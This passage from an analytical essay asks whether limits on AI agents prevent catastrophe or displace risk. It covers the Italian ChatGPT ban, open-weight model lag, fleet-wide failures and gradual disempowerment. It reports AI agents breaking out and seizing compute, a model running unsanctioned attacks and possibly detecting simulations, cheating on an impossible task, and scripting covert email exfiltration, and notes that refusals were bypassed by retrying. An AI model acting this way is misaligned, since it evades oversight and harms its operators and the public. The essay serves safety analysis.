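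The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant effect on overall output, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue (a bug report or request) on a given day. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two business days, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

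*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months and found that Italian output fell by 6.4% during the ban. Output was about 8% down in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% down in the fourth, so it did not recover steadily while the ban lasted. Novices' output fell by 15% and was still about 8% below its earlier level in the weeks after access returned. More experienced programmers showed no significant change.

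The two studies therefore disagree about whether the ban helped or hurt beginners. The length of the study period doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues still found an 8.7% fall in total output in the first week alone. They counted how much each person did, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything that day. Bonabi and colleagues also defined novices as the newest quarter of users, compared with roughly the newer half in the other study. The longer study is probably the better guide to how much output is lost during a month-long ban, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

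Both groups of researchers looked for signs that Italians got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban, then compared this with what did happen. Searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index on the first working day after the ban and averaged 21 points above the estimate that week. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, rose by roughly a tenth, while use of its ordinary entry points barely changed.

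The search index measures interest, not how many people reached ChatGPT. Those who did were using the same model, with whatever safeguards OpenAI had built in, so they had evaded the ban without moving to a less controlled AI system. The added risk would mostly have been to their employers. Many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so Kreitmeir and Raschky expect that people mainly used them on private devices and at home, where a company usually keeps no logs and sets no permissions.

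*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) makes the stronger claim, in its subtitle, that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it. In its full sample of 15,299 observations, use was slightly higher in those countries, and the difference was statistically significant. In a smaller sample of 2,220, labelled "clean", use was lower in those countries, but the difference was not significant. Scientists there may also have other reasons to use ChatGPT, such as writing in a second language, so these results are weak evidence that bans increase use.

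Few Italians seem to have switched to other AI tools during the ban, although the evidence is thin. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if programmers had switched to it, output would have fallen less in projects whose languages Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects that used only other languages. The researchers considered the two falls similar and found no evidence of substantial switching. But the fall was smaller where Copilot was fully supported, as switching would predict, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount.

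The two studies also disagree about which other chatbots were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe Claude and Bard as still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. If Bonabi and colleagues are right, Italians had no obvious chatbot to switch to. They have many in 2026, so a similar ban could shift much more work to other chatbots.

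### How long before an open-weight substitute exists

Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

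The gap between open-weight and leading closed models has narrowed in hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on 70 short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI considers the longer attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

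Both estimates may be too low for work that doesn't resemble the tests. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight.

A lag of this size makes little difference to ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made closed models so profitable. Merging duplicate customer records doesn't require the best model, so a company frustrated by its provider's limits could probably move that job to an open-weight model today.

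The lag matters more when a developer holds back a model because of what it can do. After Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its customers waited two months for a similar model, less time than an open-weight equivalent was likely to take. If the gap that AISI measured held, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November, though AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat such a large jump. Customers could also turn to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that same April. AISI ranks the gains in hacking ability of both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest it has seen.

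Moving to open weights weakens protection against malicious users much more than protection against a company's own accidents. Once people have copies of a model, its developer can't reliably monitor them, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past this by trying a few more times. A company can still put an open-weight model in a sandbox with narrow permissions. It can also run the model on its own computers, so its customer list never goes to an outside provider.

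Growing use of open-weight models would also be poor evidence of displacement, because companies could switch to them for the lower price alone. On tasks that the open-weight V4-Pro and the closed Claude Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI found that V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### What the displacement condition still lacks

The condition from earlier can be turned around to ask how dangerous displaced work has to be before a constraint backfires. If a share d of the work moves, total risk rises once

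r_u > r_c + (r₀ − r_c) / d

where r₀ is the risk of the work before the constraint, r_c its risk under the constraint and r_u its risk in the less controlled system.

If r₀ is 10 and a quarter of the work moves to less controlled systems, an approval prompt that stops 13.6% of the harm lowers r_c to 8.64. The prompt then increases total risk if the displaced work becomes more than about 1.4 times as risky as before. An automated check that stops 89% of the harm lowers r_c to 1.1, so it increases total risk only if the displaced work becomes more than about 3.7 times as risky. Moving work to a personal account without backups or logs could plausibly exceed the first threshold, but it is much harder to judge whether it would exceed the second.

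The evidence on d is still thin. The 25% of Claude Code sessions in bypass mode was measured, but it covers only one way of avoiding one product's prompts, and those sessions mostly return to the old level of risk. For unapproved tools and changes of provider, the evidence here is not enough to separate the effect of constraint from the effects of price, habit or the lack of an approved tool.

There is even less evidence on r_u. The Italian studies counted code and didn't measure harm. Anthropic's comparison of harm in real sessions covered manual approval and the automated check, but not bypass mode. AISI measured what open-weight models can do, not what people do with them after leaving a constrained product. Trajectory Labs came closest by running the same attacks with the checks on and off, but it measured success rates on planted instructions rather than harm per task. To estimate r_u,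 a company would have to find the tasks its staff had moved elsewhere and compare incidents from those tasks with incidents from similar tasks that stayed.

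## Whether limits on agents' actions prevent catastrophes

Some people accept that companies should sandbox their agents and keep backups, but doubt that this does much to prevent a catastrophe. Verma (2026) makes one version of this argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. Verma argues that people can't contain what they can't detect. AI companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the breakouts of summer 2026, but people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what agents can do.

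This third view combines the supporters' worry about catastrophe with the critics' doubt that limits prevent one. How accurate it is depends on how the catastrophe would happen.

### Five routes to a catastrophe

| Route, with an example | What a bound could stop | What a bound would miss | What undo could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: an agent corrupts a hospital group's records | Damage to any records its login can't change | The same fault in thousands of other agents | Restore the records, but not the health of patients harmed in the meantime |
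| Misuse: a criminal uses agents to attack a water company | Attacks through agents whose limits somebody else sets | Agents the criminal runs without limits, and harmful advice | Restore computers, but not lives |
| Loss of control: agents take over servers and resist removal | Access to the servers in the first place | A way in that nobody foresaw | Little, if the agents also control the backups |
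| AI research: an agent weakens the safety training of a developer's next model | Copying or deleting the model | A harmful change that looks like ordinary research | Discard the model, if someone notices before release |
| Slow loss of influence: people can no longer do the work that agents do for them | Very little, because people authorised every step | The growing dependence | Less each year, as people lose the skills |

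Limits work best on accidents, because the agent isn't trying to get around them. An agent that corrupts one hospital's records by mistake has no reason to try to get into the next hospital's. An accident that killed sixty people across a hospital group would exceed the casualty threshold in California's law, so restricting what the agent's login can reach and restoring records quickly could prevent some catastrophes. The third view is therefore too pessimistic about accidents that begin with a single agent.

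Limits prevent misuse only if someone other than the attacker sets them. Giving a company's database agent a login with few permissions limits what a stranger can do by hijacking it with a planted instruction, but criminals who run their own agents choose the permissions themselves. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, a newsletter article, cites an FBI alert of 13 November 2026 about hackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework that uses AI to automate break-ins from reconnaissance to data theft. These hackers have no reason to add an approval prompt. A model's provider can still refuse their requests or close their accounts, unless they run a downloaded open-weight model.

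Limits on actions also don't cover advice. A chatbot without any tools could still give expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Developers have to prevent that by limiting the dangerous information the model contains and the questions it answers.

A United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in September 2026 as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Under this definition, limits on the system have already failed once control is lost, so they can prevent a loss of control but can't end one. Recovery then depends on whether people still control the machines that hold the backups.

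Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks significant losses of control are already happening. Hindustan Times quotes him as saying the agents that broke into Hugging Face also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. He notes that such events have so far stayed in cyberspace but thinks they could easily occur in financial markets. The Hugging Face attack ended after about two and a half days, far short of the lasting loss of control that would count as a catastrophe.

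Limits on customers' agents don't apply to the agents that help developers build new models. Those agents need access to training code and large amounts of computing power, and their mistakes can carry over into the next model. Suppose a research agent edits the data that teaches a model to obey a shutdown command. A sandbox could stop the agent from copying the model to an outside server, but it couldn't detect a subtly bad edit. Reviewers could reverse the edit if they found it before release, but after release, a correction at the laboratory wouldn't fix the copies outsiders already had.

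IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI may help build more capable successors faster than safety measures improve. If he is right, AI research agents are the most important ones to limit, but they are also the ones a developer in a race would be most reluctant to slow down.

### Many agents, each within its limit

A cap on each agent doesn't limit what many agents lose together. If a company or a whole industry runs 100,000 agents and each can lose $10,000, the most they can lose is

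100,000 × $10,000 = $1 billion

which is California's threshold for property damage. Whether they would ever lose that much depends on whether they fail together.

Suppose 100,000 agents each have a one in 1,000 chance of losing their full $10,000 in a given year. If the failures are independent, about 100 agents will fail, give or take 10 or 20, and the total loss will be close to $1 million. The chance that all 100,000 fail is effectively zero. If instead the agents fail only because of a fault they all share, they lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $1 billion in the other. The average loss is still $1 million a year, and each agent is as reliable as before, so a company that tested its agents one at a time could not tell the two situations apart.

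Even if the shared fault accounts for only 1% of each agent's risk, the chance of losing the whole $1 billion is one in 100,000 a year.

Agents can fail together in several ways. Thousands may run on the same model and misread an instruction in the same way. Anthropic also warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory file loads again each time the agent starts. If many agents read that file, one attack reaches all of them. Agents can also spread an attack when they trust another agent's report more than they would trust the web page it came from. Anthropic expects human supervision that relies on watching and interrupting agents to become less effective as their number grows.

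Agents can also cause harm together even when each one works properly. Suppose a million homes have agents that each turn on a 3-kilowatt heater when electricity gets cheaper at midnight. Demand jumps by 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. Every agent has stayed within its household's limit, and anyone can turn a heater off again. But the resulting blackout could kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

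### Harmless steps in a harmful order

A single agent can cause similar trouble by taking many small steps. Osogami assumes that developers won't let agents take plainly dangerous actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action may be safe in normal conditions, but a long series of them can create conditions in which the next one isn't. For example, an agent might switch a factory to a cheaper supplier, reduce its stock of spare parts and postpone an inspection. A manager could sensibly approve any one of these changes, but together they leave the factory with an untested part and no replacement.

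Nobody can check every sequence of actions in advance. With 20 permitted actions, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five steps and about 10⁷⁸ of sixty steps, the length of the database agent's job. Osogami therefore wants to limit the length of sequences. But the number of sequences also weakens his case for raising the limit gradually, because the evidence that shorter sequences are safe can only come from a sample, and an agent that plans well may find a rare harmful sequence that the sample missed.

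Splitting the work among several agents could get around a limit on each agent's actions. Fifty agents that each take 20 actions complete 1,000 between them, even if each is limited to 25. Osogami therefore proposes counting the actions of cooperating agents as one connected graph, with links where one agent passes its results to another. A central controller could keep this count, or the agents could report their actions to each other. He has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance, as with the million heaters.

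Osogami intends his proposal to slow the growth of agents' autonomy. People usually catch their own mistakes before they spread, partly because they work slowly. He doesn't think developers can rely on that with agents that work much faster and on a much larger scale.

### Reversible choices that nobody can afford to reverse

Agents could also contribute to a lasting loss of human control without making a mistake or breaking a rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies, governments and culture have served people reasonably well partly because all three depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, people could gradually lose their leverage, even if no AI system ever seeks power. The losses could also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need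 many workers could use their wealth to influence the laws that protect people.

Every step towards this outcome may look reversible. Suppose a hospital lets an agent schedule its nurses. After a month, the five people who used to do the work could take it back the next day. After three years, they have left, the ward's many scheduling exceptions are recorded only in the agent's notes, and training replacements would take nine months. The hospital still has the authority to undo its decision, but it no longer has staff who can do the work.

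Competition can make it even harder to go back from agents to people. If a company has $100 million in annual revenue and $90 million in costs, and replacing its agents with people would raise those costs by 15%, its $10 million profit would become a $3.5 million loss. If all its rivals also replaced their agents, prices could rise to cover the difference, but the company can't force its rivals to do that. A government could, although it might hesitate if companies in other countries kept their agents.

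Permissions and sandboxes do almost nothing about this, because the agents are doing what their owners want. A company would need a different kind of limit, such as keeping enough trained staff to run the work without agents. Airlines have pilots practise flying by hand for a similar reason. Approval prompts might make the problem worse if managers who click "approve" all day believe they are still in charge.

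The argument by Kulveit and his co-authors is theoretical. It depends on AI replacing people in most of the roles that give them influence. People would also still have votes and legal ownership, and they might use both to protect themselves long before they lost their leverage. But if people are already losing influence in this way, each change would look like a success, so companies' incident reports would not show the loss.

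### The same limit against a stronger model

Limits also have to hold as models improve. AISI tested this with Zero Energy, a simulated company network. It hardened the network with help from a security firm and did not plant a way in. The agents started on a computer with access to the network but no login for its main systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's computers.

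Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $168 and 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that had tested these defences only against GPT-5.6 Sol would have had good reason to trust them.

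The attack was easier than it would be in practice. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, nobody responded to alarms, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the agents start from a better position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agents were also breaking into a network rather than out of a sandbox, but the two tasks need similar skills, so the test is still a good reason to retest a sandbox with each new model.

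A stronger model may also be more likely to attack. In AISI's September 2026 simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The simulations touched no live systems, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off. AISI considers the main weakness of the result to be that the model may have detected the simulation and changed its behavior.

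OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra behaves better in ordinary work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, it was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's realistic browsing and office tests, it was also significantly less likely to take destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised payments.

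Both sets of results could be right, because AISI tested the model on cybersecurity with its safeguards off, while OpenAI mostly tested everyday jobs. If so, a stronger model could have fewer failures overall but be more likely to get past its limits in the few cases that matter most. Neither organisation measured q, the share of severe cases in which a cap fails, and a company that saw its incident count fall might loosen its limits just as q was rising.

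### The climb to Armageddon

If limits delay failures without preventing them, they could make the eventual failure worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne develop this idea into an argument against safety measures in general. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall farther, and it would be kinder to refuse.

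The argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

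A simple model, which is not theirs, shows how strong the argument is if these premises hold. Suppose a failure in the first year does 2 units of damage, and the damage doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. If each year brings a chance p of failure until one happens, the expected damage from the first failure is

2p / (2p − 1)

for any p above one half. Better safety that lowers p from 75% to 60% doubles the expected damage, from 3 units to 6. At 50% or below, the expected damage has no finite limit, because the long delays allow so much doubling.

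The result changes if we relax the assumptions. In the table's third column, we assume that people make AI safe after five years, so a failure may never happen. In the last column, failure is still certain, but we assume that some limit caps the damage at 4 units however powerful AI becomes.

| Chance of failure each year | Danger never ends | Danger ends after five years | Danger never ends, but damage can't exceed 4 units |
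|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 20% | No finite limit | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| 5% | No finite limit | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 1% | No finite limit | 0.6 | 4.0 |

If the danger ends after five years, mediocre safety is worse than poor safety, but very good safety is far better than either. If damage is limited, delay can still make things worse, but only modestly. The original argument therefore depends heavily on failure being certain and on damage growing without limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their reasoning applies only until AI is powerful enough to reach it.

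Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, including the optimists' claim that safety could improve faster than danger grows, so that no failure occurs. They answer that safety always relies on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than damage is to cause, and that even a brief lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues consider an objection they call holism, which is that what happens after the first failure also matters, because people may learn from it or AI's benefits may outweigh the harm. They reply that if safety makes the first failure worse, it will make each later one worse for the same reason. The incidents of July 2026 weaken this reply. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their containment after failures that, as far as anyone has reported, killed nobody, so developers can learn before a failure kills 10,000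 people.

The philosophers concede the most to mitigation, the reply closest to limits on agents. They don't object to ordinary measures that reduce harm, unless the measures encourage faster development of more powerful AI. They also imagine fixing handles to the rock to make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she slips. They accept that this could be a great idea even though she would climb higher.

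A spending cap or a narrow login reduces the damage when an agent fails, but its effect on developers' decisions is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that limiting the damage justifies deploying more capable agents. This is a sensible trade if the limits hold. If they hold only against weaker models, they could encourage developers to deploy a more powerful agent that the limits can't contain, and so contribute to the kind of failure that Cappelen and colleagues fear.

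### Limits that reach further

Supporters of bounds can answer many of these objections, but only by going well beyond limits on individual agents.

The fleet problem has the most direct solution, a cap on all the agents together. A company with 100,000 agents could let each spend up to $10,000 but halt them all once their combined spending reached $5 million in a day. A shared fault would then cost $5 million instead of $1 billion before anyone had to make a decision. The company would have to raise the cap before a busy holiday, or the cap would stop legitimate orders too.

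A cap on total losses is harder to arrange when the agents belong to many owners. If 2,000 companies each limit their agents' combined losses to $100,000, the total loss could still reach $200 million. Only a model provider, a bank or a payment network might see the whole pattern, and their customers may not want to be watched that closely. A cap on financial losses also doesn't account for any deaths the agents cause.

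Independent layers of protection help when an agent finds an unforeseen way around a limit. A company gains more by combining a sandbox with a bank's own checks on payments than by adding a second sandbox that may share the first one's flaws. AISI thinks developers may need sandboxes and monitoring as well as OpenAI's standard safeguards to prevent harm from models like GPT-6 Astra. But according to Help Net Security, AISI also warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

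Faster detection matters most when harm spreads. If agents control one computer and double the number every hour, they will have 16 after four hours and nearly 17 million after a day, assuming they can find that many vulnerable machines. A security team would have a small clean-up to do if it noticed within four hours, but might face a national emergency if it noticed the next day. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours, so a team that detected it in the first hour would have had plenty of time to respond. AISI didn't test whether a team could detect it that soon. If Verma is right that detection lags behind, the reliance on early detection is the weakest part of the supporters' answer.

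Haigh applies the same ideas to potential victims. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he wants British organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, and maintain tested backups. These measures protect a water company whether the attacker is a criminal, a misconfigured agent or an agent nobody can stop, so they protect against misuse far better than permissions on a customer's agent do. Haigh acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Many organisations have presumably heard it and not followed it.

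Developers can also withhold a dangerous ability by delaying a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or by removing certain material from the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that such filtering removed the dangerous ability from open-weight protein models without doing much harm to their other abilities. But fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, may undo the protection. Withholding is the only one of these measures that prevents a chatbot from giving expert advice on weapons, and it loses much of its value once an open-weight substitute is available.

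Limits on agents' actions do little to prevent a slow loss of human influence. Preventing that would require deciding how much work to hand over to agents.

### What near misses can and can't show

No AI agent is known to have caused a catastrophe yet, so there is no direct measurement of how much limits reduce the risk, and a few years without a catastrophe would not provide one. If limits cut the annual chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of going ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%, so even ten such years would be weak evidence that the limits had helped.

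Near misses are evidence that something can happen. Since July 2026, it is no longer reasonable to doubt that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack an outside company without being asked. Near misses can also show whether an alarm works. In one of AISI's tests, staff had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. AISI reports that this triggered a security alert, did no damage and leaked nothing.

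We can learn little about limits from other near misses. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, so we can't tell whether a sandbox or a network filter would have stopped the copying. The case is evidence about what the agent was inclined to do, though OpenAI isn't sure why it wrote the scripts.

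The risk of a catastrophe is also very hard to estimate from smaller failures. Suppose a company records 100 failures whose costs fit the Pareto curve used earlier, with a tail exponent of 1.1. The 95% range for the exponent would run from about 0.88 to 1.32. The chance that a failure costs more than $1 billion is about 140 times higher with an exponent of 0.88 than with one of 1.32. This calculation also assumes that the largest failures follow the same curve as the small ones. They may not, because a shared fault or a determined agent could cause a catastrophe in a way that everyday mistakes never would.

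The public also sees only some of the near misses. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of these episodes may turn out to be harmless.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would easily be a catastrophe. His forecast is an informed judgement about what agents may soon be able to do, but he doesn't estimate how much any particular limit would lower the chance of such an attack.

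People can also blame AI for damage it didn't cause. When outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary said an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence. IBTimes UK reports ordinary explanations for three of the outages: a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a router installation at the FAA and a software bug at JPMorgan Chase. Officials and the companies reported no evidence of malicious activity. If agents ever do cause an outage on that scale, investigators may not be able to tell it from an ordinary technical failure without logs that the agents couldn't alter.
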